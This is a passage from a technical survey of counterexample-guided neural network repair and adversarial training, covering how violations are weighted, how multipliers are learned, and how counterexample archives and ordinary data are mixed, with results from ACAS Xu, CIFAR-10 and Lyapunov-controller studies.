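Heavier weights tended to reduce accuracy when Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran DL2 on CIFAR-10, trying five weights on each image. On one image, all five repairs succeeded, and accuracy fell steadily from 63.4% with a weight of 0.01 to 60.2% with 0.5. Accuracy was lower with the heaviest weight than with the lightest for nearly every image on which both runs finished. Most of these networks were still more accurate than before repair, but some trained with the heaviest weight ended slightly below the original 58.6%.

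To improve accuracy after repair, Boetius and colleagues recommend matching the initial penalty weight to the size of the violations rather than changing the search tool. The advice is plausible because the scale of a satisfaction function is arbitrary. Another ACAS Xu property, φ1, requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500. With equal weights, exceeding this limit by 100 gives a penalty 500 times as large as breaking φ2 by 0.2. Strictly speaking, the effect of a linear penalty on training depends on how steeply f_Sat changes with the network's parameters, but that slope also grows with the scale.

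They support the advice only indirectly, by showing that changing the search tool barely affected accuracy. They started their weights at 1/16 instead of 1. Median accuracy on ACAS Xu was 99.6%, compared with 99.5% in the earlier paper, but the two sets of repairs also differ in other ways. Starting with a low weight also takes longer. If a counterexample needs a weight of 2, doubling from 1/16 requires six training runs, while doubling from 1 requires two.

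### Learning the weights during training

SpecRepair's weights can only rise within a round, so a counterexample that was briefly difficult keeps its heavy weight. Lagrangian methods let the weights move in both directions. They treat each weight as an estimate of the multiplier, written λᵢ, and adjust it throughout training:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η · cᵢ(θ))

A violation makes cᵢ negative and raises the weight. When the network more than satisfies the constraint, the weight falls, possibly to zero. The constant η sets how fast the weight changes. In the small problem, with η = 1 and θ fully retrained after each adjustment, the weight goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, while θ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. The weight approaches the multiplier without overshooting, but θ is always slightly too low, so a repair would still need a margin.

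The main advantage of learning the weights is that nobody has to guess them. Ramirez and colleagues describe training a network under a constraint that at least half its parameters be zero. Searching for a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. In another task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The Lagrangian method came within one percentage point of this target for a wide range of values of η, and none of the fixed weights they tried did. Both comparisons involve the weighted sums they criticise, so they provide little evidence about penalties on violations alone. Learned weights can swing back and forth, and on the cosine problem the method found the answer only with a controller that strongly damped these swings.

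### Sampling violations instead of taking the worst

*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) applies a learned multiplier to adversarial training, but uses it to protect accuracy on unaltered images. The method minimises the loss on altered images, subject to a limit ρ on the average loss on unaltered ones. If the loss on unaltered images exceeds ρ, the multiplier rises and gives those images more weight in training. In one run, the multiplier rose at first, brought that loss under the limit within several passes over the data, and then declined.

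They also prove that training can draw an alteration of each image at random from a suitable distribution instead of searching for the worst one. The probability of drawing an alteration is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a cut-off. A high cut-off leaves only alterations close to the worst, and a lower one includes milder ones. The right cut-off is hard to calculate, so in practice they set it to zero, which makes an alteration with twice the loss twice as likely to be drawn. They draw from this distribution approximately by adding random noise to the steps of PGD.

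The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES and MART are established methods that balance ordinary and attacked images with a fixed weight.

| Training method | Ordinary images | 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| Sampling, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Sampling, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Sampling, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
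| Sampling, fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Sampling, fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Loosening the limit from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the score on ordinary images by 3.9 points and raised the score under attack by 3.3. With ρ = 0.8, the method did better than all three other methods on both measures.

Robey and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weight during training is important, because none of their ten fixed weights matched the robustness of the best runs with a learned weight. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. A fixed weight of 0.1 did better on both measures than the learned weight with ρ = 0.5. Robustness also rose as the fixed weight fell, and 0.1 was the lowest they tried, so a smaller one might have closed the remaining gap. The results don't isolate the benefit of sampling either, since the method also treats ordinary images differently from standard PGD training.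 Finally, the comparison used PGD-type attacks, which failed to reveal some of the damage from early-stopped training in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

### A multiplier for every point

More recent work gives each training point its own multiplier, which is closer to what a repair loop needs. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) drops the average loss and requires only that the loss on each training example stay below a limit. Examples that are hard to fit get large multipliers, while the multipliers on easy examples fall to zero, so those examples stop influencing the network. On CIFAR-10, requiring a probability of at least 0.6 for every correct label gave 92% test accuracy, compared with 93% for ordinary training.

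The method works poorly when the constraints conflict. A collection of face photographs contained duplicates labelled with different ages, so no network could fit every label exactly. Some multipliers kept growing and destabilised training. The average squared error on test images was 0.47, compared with 0.42 for ordinary training. Ramirez and colleagues therefore let each multiplier decay a little at every step, so that it settles at a value proportional to the remaining violation. With a well-chosen rate of decay, the error fell to 0.38.

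This version is mathematically equivalent to minimising a squared penalty, which doesn't fully enforce constraints. That is useful when some constraints are impossible to meet, but in a repair it would leave counterexamples behind. Although the two formulations lead to the same solution in theory, adjusting the multipliers gave 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while minimising the squared penalty directly gave 88% with the same limit. How the weights change during training evidently matters too.

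*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that must hold for every possible input when training sees only a random sample. One example, close to the small problem above, is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1. The answer is θ = 0, and the multiplier is again 2, all of it at x = 0. A random sample almost never contains that point. If inputs near zero are common enough, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N samples. If they are extremely rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/log N, so going from a thousand samples to a million only halves it.

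Boero and colleagues suggest capping the multipliers, which makes the result less sensitive to rare inputs. They show that a cap of γ corresponds to a linear penalty on violations with a fixed weight of γ. In their example, averaging this penalty over evenly distributed inputs gives θ = 2/(2 + γ), which doesn't reach zero for any finite γ. The penalty loses its threshold because the one input that matters, x = 0, has a negligible share of the average. A verifier would return this input in its first search, and a weight of 2 on it alone gives exactly θ = 0.

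## Weighting counterexamples by severity

SpecRepair doubles a counterexample's penalty weight when retraining fails to remove it, regardless of the violation's size. A loss can automatically emphasise severe violations, and how strongly it does so depends on the formula that combines the violations.

### Raising violations to a power

Dai and colleagues measure the violation η at each counterexample and count it as zero where the network already satisfies the condition. They then combine the violations in a p-norm:

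(η₁^p + η₂^p + … + η_N^p)^(1/p)

Differentiating this with respect to ηᵢ gives ηᵢ^(p−1) times a factor that is the same for every counterexample. Each counterexample's weight in a gradient step is therefore proportional to ηᵢ^(p−1). For two violations of sizes 1 and 2, the weight divides like this:

| p | Share of the smaller violation | Share of the larger violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
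| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 11% | 89% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| ∞ | 0% | 100% |

Dai and colleagues offer 1, 4 and infinity as choices of p, and describe the 4-norm as a smooth approximation of the largest violation. The approximation is poor when there are many mild violations. If the list contains a thousand violations of size 1 and one of size 2, then at p = 4 the severe violation has eight times the weight of each mild one, but less than 1% of the total weight. It reaches half of the total only at about p = 11.

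Taking the root at the end also matters. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as the violations shrink, which is why the penalty stops short of satisfying a constraint. A p-norm avoids this because halving every violation leaves the weight on each counterexample unchanged. With a single counterexample, the p-norm equals the violation for every p.

A high power also magnifies any difference in scale between properties. On ACAS Xu, a violation of φ1 can easily be 500 times as large as one of φ2 without being obviously worse. In a joint 4-norm, the φ1 violation would have 125 million times the weight. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a separate norm for each of the two Lyapunov conditions and adding the results. Even if one condition has only tiny violations left, its norm still contributes a full-strength gradient.

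If some setting of the network's weights satisfies every counterexample on the list, its loss is zero for every p. The choice of p then affects only how training reaches zero loss and which violations remain if it stops early. Dai and colleagues' main results don't compare the three values of p. Their other procedure, which trains on only the largest violation of each condition, solved the twelve-variable quadrotor, so putting all the weight on the worst point can work. But that procedure searched for a new worst point after every step, whereas a norm over a fixed list can only shift weight between points already on it.

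### Points that already satisfy the property

The p-norm above ignores a point as soon as the network satisfies the property there, because it uses a hinge, max(0, v). Here v is the violation with its sign kept, so it is negative at satisfied points. A common alternative is the softplus, log(1 + e^v), a smooth curve that approaches the hinge at both ends but is never exactly zero. Its slope gives each point's weight:

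| v | Weight with hinge | Weight with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (clear violation) | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 (slight violation) | 1 | 0.52 |
| −0.1 (barely satisfied) | 0 | 0.48 |
| −2 (satisfied) | 0 | 0.12 |
| −5 (easily satisfied) | 0 | 0.007 |

The softplus treats points that slightly violate the constraint almost the same as points that barely satisfy it. This is sensible if the next update could easily turn one into the other. Like a margin, the softplus also pushes points that barely satisfy the constraint further from violating it.

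The drawback is that satisfied points usually far outnumber violations, so their small weights can add up. Ten thousand points at v = −5 have a combined weight of about 67, compared with 0.88 for one violation of size 2. Most of each update might therefore come from points that need no correction. Replacing v with 10v and dividing the resulting loss by 10 makes the curve sharper, so only satisfied points very close to the boundary keep much influence. A hinge loss with a margin has a similar effect and gives training a clear stopping point, because the loss reaches zero once every point satisfies the property by the required amount.

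Cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, behaves like a softplus. With two classes, it is exactly the softplus of the amount by which the wrong class's score exceeds the right one's. Ordinary training therefore already gives bad mistakes more weight than near misses, although no image's weight can exceed 1.

### Real violations and approximate ones

Some verifiers report points at which the network isn't actually wrong. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, deal with this problem in systems subject to random disturbances. A neural network controls the system, which must reach a target region before it enters an unsafe one. To prove that this happens with probability at least ρ, they train a second network, V, to meet three conditions:

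- V(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − ρ)) at every unsafe state
- log E[exp V(x′)] < V(x) at every state outside the target where V is at or below the unsafe level

In the last condition, x′ is the random next state and E is the average over the disturbances. V therefore tends to fall, so it is unlikely to climb from the starting level to the unsafe level.

The verifier divides the state space into cells and tests one point in each. For the result to cover the whole cell, V must fall at that point by more than roughly τK, where τ is the cell size and K bounds how quickly V at the next state can change as the current state varies. Suppose V falls by 0.3 at the tested point and τK is 0.5. The point satisfies the decrease condition but fails the test. This is a soft violation, which smaller cells may remove. If V does not fall at the tested point, the violation is hard and refining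 the grid cannot remove it.

When every violation is soft, the verifier splits the failing cells and tests again. It uses how badly each test failed to estimate how small the new cells must be. In the example, with τ = 0.01 and K = 50, it would roughly halve the cell size. A fixed rule that cut cells to a tenth of their size would replace each failing cell with about 100 new ones in two dimensions, most of them unnecessary.

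As soon as the verifier finds a hard violation, it stops splitting cells and sends all current violations, hard and soft, back to training. The loss doesn't weight the two kinds separately. For the third condition, the loss averages a hinge over the training points, and each hinge includes an allowance for the size of the cells. A soft violation has the same weight as a hard one if V falls by less than this allowance at that point, and no weight if V falls by clearly more.

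Training on soft violations can help, because removing them lets the verifier complete its proof with larger cells. But a large allowance makes V harder to train. Badings and colleagues start with a fairly large allowance and, in most tasks, multiply the cell size in the loss by 0.8 after each round. After ten rounds the cell size is about a tenth of its original value, so points that are merely difficult to verify gradually lose their influence.

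They also add a small fixed margin to each condition, 0.1 for the first two and 0.01 for the third. They keep the last margin small because a larger one, like the softplus, could lead training to improve points that are no longer violations instead of fixing those that are.

Badings and colleagues vary the verifier in their experiments, so the results don't show whether hard violations should have more weight. They say future work could improve the choice of counterexamples. Yarbrough and colleagues don't face this weighting question because their tests are exact within each linear piece, so every counterexample is real.

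The logarithm in the second condition also shows how much severity depends on scale. An earlier kind of certificate had no logarithm, so for ρ = 0.999999 its value had to reach 1,000,000 at every unsafe state. If the value was 1 at one unsafe state and 500,000 at another, the violation at the first state was only twice as large as at the second. On the logarithmic scale, the violations are 13.8 and 0.69, a ratio of 20. In a 4-norm, the first state would have 8 times the weight of the second on the original scale and about 7,900 times on the logarithmic one. Badings and colleagues' loss avoids this effect because for this condition it uses only the worst point, which is the same on both scales.

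### Favouring images near the decision boundary

The reweighting method in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) seemed to work well until other researchers tested it with a different attack. The paper reports that even large networks struggled to reach zero error on altered training images after 100 passes over the data. Meanwhile, PGD fooled the network on fewer and fewer of these images, and those on which it still succeeded became a small minority with little influence on an equally weighted loss.

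Their method, GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the answer. To estimate an image's distance from the boundary, it runs PGD for K steps and counts the number of steps, κ, at which the network still gives the right answer. The image's weight is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where λ adjusts how many images receive a high weight. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weights before rescaling are:

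| Steps survived, κ | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

Much like a hinge, the formula gives almost no weight to an image that survives every step. But κ measures how easily PGD can cause a mistake, not how large the final violation is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the loss is a poor guide to an image's importance here, because a network trained on its worst altered images learns to prevent large losses. They admit that the formula is a heuristic and that the best choice of weights is an open question.

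In one set of experiments, GAIRAT weighted all images equally for the first 30 passes, because the decision boundary is uninformative until the network has learned to classify. After that, GAIRAT had a higher error than standard adversarial training on altered training images but a lower error on altered test images, so it seemed to reduce overfitting.

On a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT reached 53.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the end of training, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about one point. GAIRAT led by four points under a stronger version of PGD that made five attempts of 40 steps each.

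### Multiplying the class scores

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10. They changed PGD only by multiplying the network's class scores by 10 before calculating the loss that guides the attack. This doesn't change the network's prediction for any image, because the highest score stays the highest. They kept the same limit on how much the attack could change each image.

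| Training method | 20-step PGD | Five attempts of 40 steps | 20-step PGD, scores × 10 | Five attempts, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.7% | 46.1% | 52.6% | 50.0% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.8% | 45.8% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 50.3% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

An attacker can use either the original or the rescaled scores, so the lower accuracy is the relevant one. By that measure, GAIRAT's seven-point lead under 20-step PGD became a deficit of nearly three points. Hitaj and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.01 to 100 and found that the other two networks were least robust with their scores unchanged.

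The attack works because PGD uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and this gradient combines directions towards all the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, one wrong class has 0.8 and the other eight have 0. The class at 0.8 is the easiest target, but it has only 22% of the weight, so the other eight can pull the attack away from it. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises its weight to more than 99%. For a network that is already confident, the same multiplication brings the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. This would explain why multiplying the scores weakened the attack against the other two networks.

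Hitaj and colleagues attribute the weakness to the reweighting, which leads the network to neglect some images and emphasise others. GAIRAT may do too little to raise the network's confidence on images with almost no weight, which leaves their scores close together. Ordinary PGD then gets a poor gradient and fails, even though a successful change to the image exists. Even running PGD for 200 small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer search of the same kind did not expose the weakness.

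It is better established that GAIRAT loses its advantage than that it falls behind. The figures for unchanged scores come from the original publications, while the GAIRAT figures for multiplied scores come from a retrained network. Pang and colleagues found that small differences in training settings can shift robustness by several points. GAIRAT also kept a good deal of robustness under the new attack. Its creators reported 59% under AutoAttack with additional training images, but that figure doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from that of the extra data.

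Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. They argue that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to stop them all, and suggest including more attacks in training. This is reasonable as a point about adversarial training but does little to justify the weights, since standard adversarial training also used PGD and held up better against the multiplied scores. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposed replacing the step count with a margin between class probabilities, on the grounds that step counts take only a few values and depend on the path the attack follows.

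GAIRAT used PGD to set the weights, create the training images and measure the result, so any failure of PGD to find adversarial images could affect all three. A loop that ended with a verifier would have found the remaining violations, which would have led to extra rounds of retraining instead of an inflated accuracy.

### Several properties at once

When a specification has several properties, training involves a similar choice between reducing their average violation and reducing the worst one. The difference is greatest when the properties conflict. Suppose one property requires θ ≥ 1 and nine others require θ ≤ 0. Minimising the average violation gives θ = 0, which satisfies nine properties and violates the tenth by 1. Minimising the worst violation gives θ = 0.5, which violates all ten by 0.5. Minimising the 4-norm of the violations gives a compromise of θ ≈ 0.32. If only fully satisfied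 properties count, minimising the average is better here, even though its worst violation is twice as large as when minimising the worst violation.

Image classifiers face such conflicts when they must resist several kinds of change. The limit may be on the largest change to any pixel, the total change across all pixels, or the Euclidean length of the change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attacked each training image in several ways and trained either on the most harmful result or on all of them. Neither approach made networks as robust to each kind of change as networks trained for that kind alone. On handwritten digits, accuracy against all three kinds together was only about 50%. They attributed this low accuracy to misleading gradients, which were also a problem for GAIRAT.

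*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) chooses among three kinds of perturbation during the attack. At every PGD step, the method tries a step of each kind and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, this gave 47.0% accuracy against all three kinds, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches. The gain came from a better search for the worst case, so it doesn't show whether training on the worst property is better than training on the average.

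The two control studies combine worst-point losses with sums or averages. Dai and colleagues add the losses for their two conditions, even when they use only the worst point for each. Badings and colleagues use the worst point for the starting and unsafe states but average over points for the third condition, which they found the hardest to satisfy. They then add the three losses, usually giving the third a weight of 10. Adding the losses means that every violated condition contributes to each training step, which may help when correcting one condition tends to break another.

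The relative weight of the conditions can decide whether training succeeds. Badings and colleagues tested their method on controllers from four learning algorithms, each trained for three different lengths of time. They counted a case as failed if at least three of ten runs took more than 30 minutes. With a weight of 10 on the third condition, the method failed for five of the twelve pendulum controllers. With a weight of 0.1 and a larger allowance for cell size, it succeeded for all twelve, though more slowly. But the second setting failed for four controllers across two other tasks, and the first had succeeded for all four. The settings differ in both the weight and the allowance, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more. Badings and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to find common settings for all tasks.

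## Keeping old counterexamples and mixing in ordinary data

A penalty weight affects training only while its counterexample is still in the training data. Most loops described so far keep every counterexample they find. A loop can instead keep a limited number, or train only on the counterexamples from the latest search.

### Two corrections that undo each other

Suppose a model computes θ₁ + θ₂x, and its output must be at least 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The performance measure J is θ₁² + θ₂², so training keeps both weights as small as the constraints allow. Both weights start at zero, so the initial output is 0 for every x.

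The verifier returns x = 1. Retraining sets both weights, θ₁ and θ₂, to 1/2. The output is then 1 at x = 1 but still 0 at x = −1, so the verifier returns x = −1 next. If training uses only this newest counterexample, it sets θ₁ to 1/2 and θ₂ to −1/2. The output is then 1 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 1, so the verifier returns x = 1 again, and the loop alternates between the two points forever. If training uses both counterexamples, it sets θ₁ to 1 and θ₂ to 0. The output is then 1 everywhere, and the loop ends.

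The model is linear and the verifier always returns a worst point at a corner. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends in this case. Their proof requires the retrained weights to satisfy every earlier counterexample, so the guarantee no longer holds if the loop discards any of them.

Retraining undoes the first correction because it takes J into account. Suppose it instead ignores J and makes the smallest change to the current weights that corrects x = −1. Starting from θ₁ = θ₂ = 1/2, this gives θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, which preserves the first correction. Whenever the constraints are linear in the weights, the smallest correcting change brings the weights closer to every setting that satisfies the whole specification.

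There is no such assurance for deep networks, but this may help explain why training on only the current worst violations can work for Lyapunov functions. Dai and colleagues solved the twelve-variable quadrotor with a procedure that has no J in its loss and takes one small step per search. Both this procedure and the one with growing training sets solved the pendulum within three hours and the planar quadrotor within a day, on larger regions than those in their timed comparison. The approach is still fragile, since Liu, Liu and Dolan's training on a single state per step never finished.

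### What a full archive costs

Suppose each search returns 1,000 counterexamples, the loop runs for 100 rounds, and each round makes one pass over the training data. A loop that trains only on the newest counterexamples processes 100,000 points. One that keeps everything processes about five million, because the archive grows each round. Capping the archive at 10,000 points reduces this to just under one million.

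The difference matters mainly when searches are fast and return many counterexamples. In the repairs by Boetius and colleagues, each round added only one counterexample and verification took much of the time, so keeping an archive added almost no overhead.

After many rounds, the network may satisfy most archived points easily. Under a hinge loss, these points contribute no gradient, but if the loss is an average, including them still shrinks the gradient from the remaining violations. Ordinary data can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues avoid this by summing the violations instead. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which trains controllers for systems whose dynamics depend on changing parameters, also computes its loss on every sample in a growing buffer.

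Yang and colleagues' method also benefits from keeping points that currently have no effect. It requires V to fall only where V is below a limit ρ, and it recalculates ρ every round. A state outside this area adds nothing to the loss, but the area may later grow to include it. If the state is still in the archive, training can correct it without waiting for PGD to find it again.

### Choosing what to drop

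Li and colleagues limit the size of the buffer in their two-stage method for neural controllers. After each round, they sort the stored states by how badly they violate the Lyapunov condition and keep only the worst k, dropping those that need the least correction. If states that satisfy the condition get negative scores instead of zero, those that barely satisfy it also rank above those that satisfy it easily. This is sensible because the next update is more likely to make the barely satisfying states violate the condition.

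Keeping only the states with the largest violations can leave out a whole failing area. Suppose the buffer holds 100 states, and the searches have found 150 with violations near 1 in one area and 20 with violations near 0.1 in another. States from the first area fill the buffer, so training uses none from the second until the violations in the first have shrunk to about the same size. Meanwhile, the violations in the second may grow.

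Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, store some counterexamples temporarily and others permanently. They start with a trained controller that turns or moves a rigid body towards a goal, and train a Lyapunov function V to estimate the states from which the controller succeeds. Every ten training steps, they search for states where V falls too little or the body leaves the permitted region, and add them to temporary buffers. When training ends, they test V on fresh samples and with a further search. They store any counterexamples from these tests permanently, empty the temporary buffers and train again, drawing half of each later batch of counterexamples from the permanent store. They repeat this up to six times.

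The pinned points are failures that remained after a full training run. In tests on five systems, leaving out all the repeated training reduced the share of starting states the estimate covered by up to 15 percentage points. This doesn't show that pinning was responsible, because the repetitions also give V more training and let the method choose the best of several versions.

The closest thing to a direct test of buffer size comes from language models. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a model on tasks with automatically checkable answers and stores the model's attempts in a buffer from which a scheduler chooses. The paper tests buffer sizes from 1,024 attempts, which corresponds to the standard method without the scheduler, to 5,120. The model did worse with the largest buffer than with the standard method, and running time generally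 rose with buffer size. The paper uses a buffer of 2,048 attempts.

It attributes the decline partly to noise and outdated data, an explanation that doesn't apply well to repair. An old attempt reflects an earlier version of the model, so it becomes less relevant as the model changes. A counterexample to φ2 is an input where the property must hold for every version of the network, so it stays valid after retraining, though it may become redundant.

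### When counterexamples pile up

Keeping every counterexample helps little if they accumulate faster than training can remove them. Li and colleagues found that this happened when the controller and V started out poor. They note that earlier methods relied on carefully tuned starting points, such as a controller from standard linear design or from reinforcement learning.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* replaces this tuning with a first stage that uses no counterexamples. It trains V to imitate the function

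W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖φ(t, x)‖^p dt)

where φ(t, x) is the system's state at time t after starting from x, the target is at zero, and a and p are positive constants. The integral runs over all future time and adds up how far the system is from the target. If the system settles at the target quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. W therefore marks out the region of attraction, which is the set of states from which the controller reaches the target.

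Simulating every trajectory to its end would take too long, so Li and colleagues simulate a short stretch, sometimes only a hundredth of a second, and estimate the rest from the value of V where the stretch ends. This gives a target for V at each training state.

In each step, PGD moves one batch of states into the current estimate of the region of attraction and another outside it, to where V is close to 1. The estimated region may collapse towards the target if all the states are outside it, and nothing encourages it to grow if they are all inside. Random sampling rarely provides both kinds of state. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training area, so a random batch of 100 states would contain, on average, fewer than one from inside the region. The training area itself starts small and expands to include the states that successful trajectories pass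 through.

By the end of this stage, nearly all trajectories from the estimated region reach the target. The second stage uses PGD counterexamples to correct the remaining violations. Extra terms in the loss keep V close to its earlier value at the target and close to 1 at the edge of the training area, so the corrections cannot easily change V's overall shape.

Li and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed. The table shows the share of runs that passed each of three checks: a formal proof succeeded, a strong PGD search found no violation, and all simulated trajectories reached the target.

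| System | Training | Proof | PGD | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cart and pole | Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart and pole | First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cart and pole | Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor | Both stages | not available | 100% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor | Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
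| Planar quadrotor | First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor | Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on counterexamples alone produced neither a controller that passed the simulation check nor a valid V. The first stage alone produced a working controller but left violations in V. Both parts were therefore necessary on these two systems, as was the choice of states in the first stage.

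The table gives success rates but not the number of counterexamples in each round, so it supports the claim about accumulation only indirectly. It also does not show whether a different buffer could have made training succeed after a poor start. Even a good start was not always enough. On the twelve-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all reached the target, but longer PGD searches often still found violations after prolonged training on counterexamples.

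### Ordinary data as a brake on side effects

In repair, the J in the training problem comes from ordinary data. A network trained only on counterexamples could satisfy φ2 by making its clear-of-conflict score very low for every input, and would then always advise the aircraft to carry on. Including ordinary inputs with their correct outputs penalizes this behavior during training.

For the digit classifier, Boetius and colleagues used the original training set of 60,000 images. Each time they retrained, they made only a tenth of a pass over it, at a tenth of the original learning rate. For ACAS Xu, they followed Bauer-Marquart and colleagues in using random inputs labelled by the original network. They set aside a second random sample for validation and stopped retraining when the loss on it began to rise, when training converged, or after 500 iterations.

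Random inputs are easy to produce in any quantity, but as a substitute for real training data they cover the input space too evenly. Real data would presumably emphasise the encounters that matter most. Labels from the original network may also be wrong near a counterexample and pull the repaired network back towards the violation, as J does in the two-weight example. Keeping old counterexamples is therefore more important when the training data include ordinary inputs labelled by the original network.

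The repaired ACAS Xu networks typically kept nearly all their advisories, so combining counterexamples with ordinary data evidently works. But the short training runs and low learning rates must also have limited side effects, and Boetius and colleagues didn't repair the same networks without ordinary data, so it's unclear how much the ordinary data helped.

Ordinary points can also help in Lyapunov training, even though there is no earlier behaviour to preserve. Tariq and colleagues train V to equal the sum of the squared distances from the goal over all future steps. V at any state should therefore equal the squared distance there plus V at the next state, and the loss can check this at points that violate no condition. Removing this part of the loss and training only on violations reduced the estimate's coverage by more than 50 percentage points on at least one of the five systems. Fitting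 V directly to simulated sums also reduced coverage by more than 50 points on at least one system, so the benefit depends on how the loss uses the ordinary points.

### How much ordinary data to mix in

Several methods use roughly equal parts of different kinds of data, but there is little evidence that an equal split is best. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026) comes closest to finding a good ratio by experiment. It trains a Lyapunov function for a pendulum and enlarges the sampling area every ten iterations by a factor between 1.1 and 2. A separate reinforcement learning agent chooses the factor.

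The trained agents expanded the area quickly at first and then more cautiously, so that about half of the sampled states were verified as safe. They ended with a larger safe region than any of the tested fixed factors produced. However, the agents controlled the rate of expansion, and the even split resulted from their choices. A loop that kept the split at half but expanded at a different rate might do no better than the fixed factors. The split is also between safe states and the rest, which is not quite the same as a split between ordinary data and counterexamples.

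Dreossi and colleagues did vary the share of counterexamples when they retrained their car detector, but the best share changed from round to round.

### A curriculum made of failures

*Teaching by Failure* (Vejendla, 2025) applies the full-archive policy to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It aims to make a small transformer handle longer inputs than those in its original training data. The tasks include adding whole numbers, sorting lists and checking whether brackets match. A short program can calculate the right answer for each of these, so failures are easy to find, but nothing proves that none remain.

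For addition, the network first trains on 10,000 sums with numbers of up to three digits. In each of five rounds, a generator produces 50,000 new sums, and the program finds those the network gets wrong. Vejendla discards failures nearly identical to examples already in the training set, adds the rest with their correct answers, and continues training on everything collected so far. The numbers get longer each round, reaching up to eleven digits in the fifth if the first round's have at most three.

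The dominant type of error changed as training went on:

| Error in addition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single carry | 65% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Several carries | 20% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Answer of the wrong length | 10% | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Other, such as a wrong digit | 5% | 5% | 15% | 50% |

Adding 27 + 5 needs a single carry, while 967 + 58 needs several. Vejendla interprets the change as a curriculum, from simple errors to complex ones, that emerges from the network's own failures. The generator probably accounts for part of the change, since longer numbers are more likely to need several carries. The text also describes wrong lengths as the main problem by round 4, but in the table they peak in round 3. The percentages are shares of each round's failures, so they do not show how many single-carry errors remained.

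Vejendla measures how well the networks handle longer inputs by plotting accuracy against input length and taking the area under the curve, where higher is better.

| Training method | Addition | Sorting | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original short examples only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Random new examples added | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Fixed curriculum by length | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Curriculum based on training loss | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
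| ALiBi, short examples only | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Counterexamples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

ALiBi changes the transformer's design so that it pays less attention to distant parts of the input. Training on counterexamples did better than ALiBi on all three tasks, but the comparison favours counterexamples because the ALiBi model was trained only on short inputs. Random new examples and the fixed curriculum are better baselines, and counterexamples did much better than both. ALiBi did better than counterexamples on three other tasks, all text classification. No program could check the answers on those tasks, so Vejendla used low confidence on long texts instead.

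The savings in time are less convincing. Vejendla reports that counterexamples took 5.6 hours to reach a score of 0.25 on sorting, and random examples took 16.5 hours. But in the main results, random examples reached only 0.16 on that task, so either the timed runs used different settings or the figures contain a mistake.

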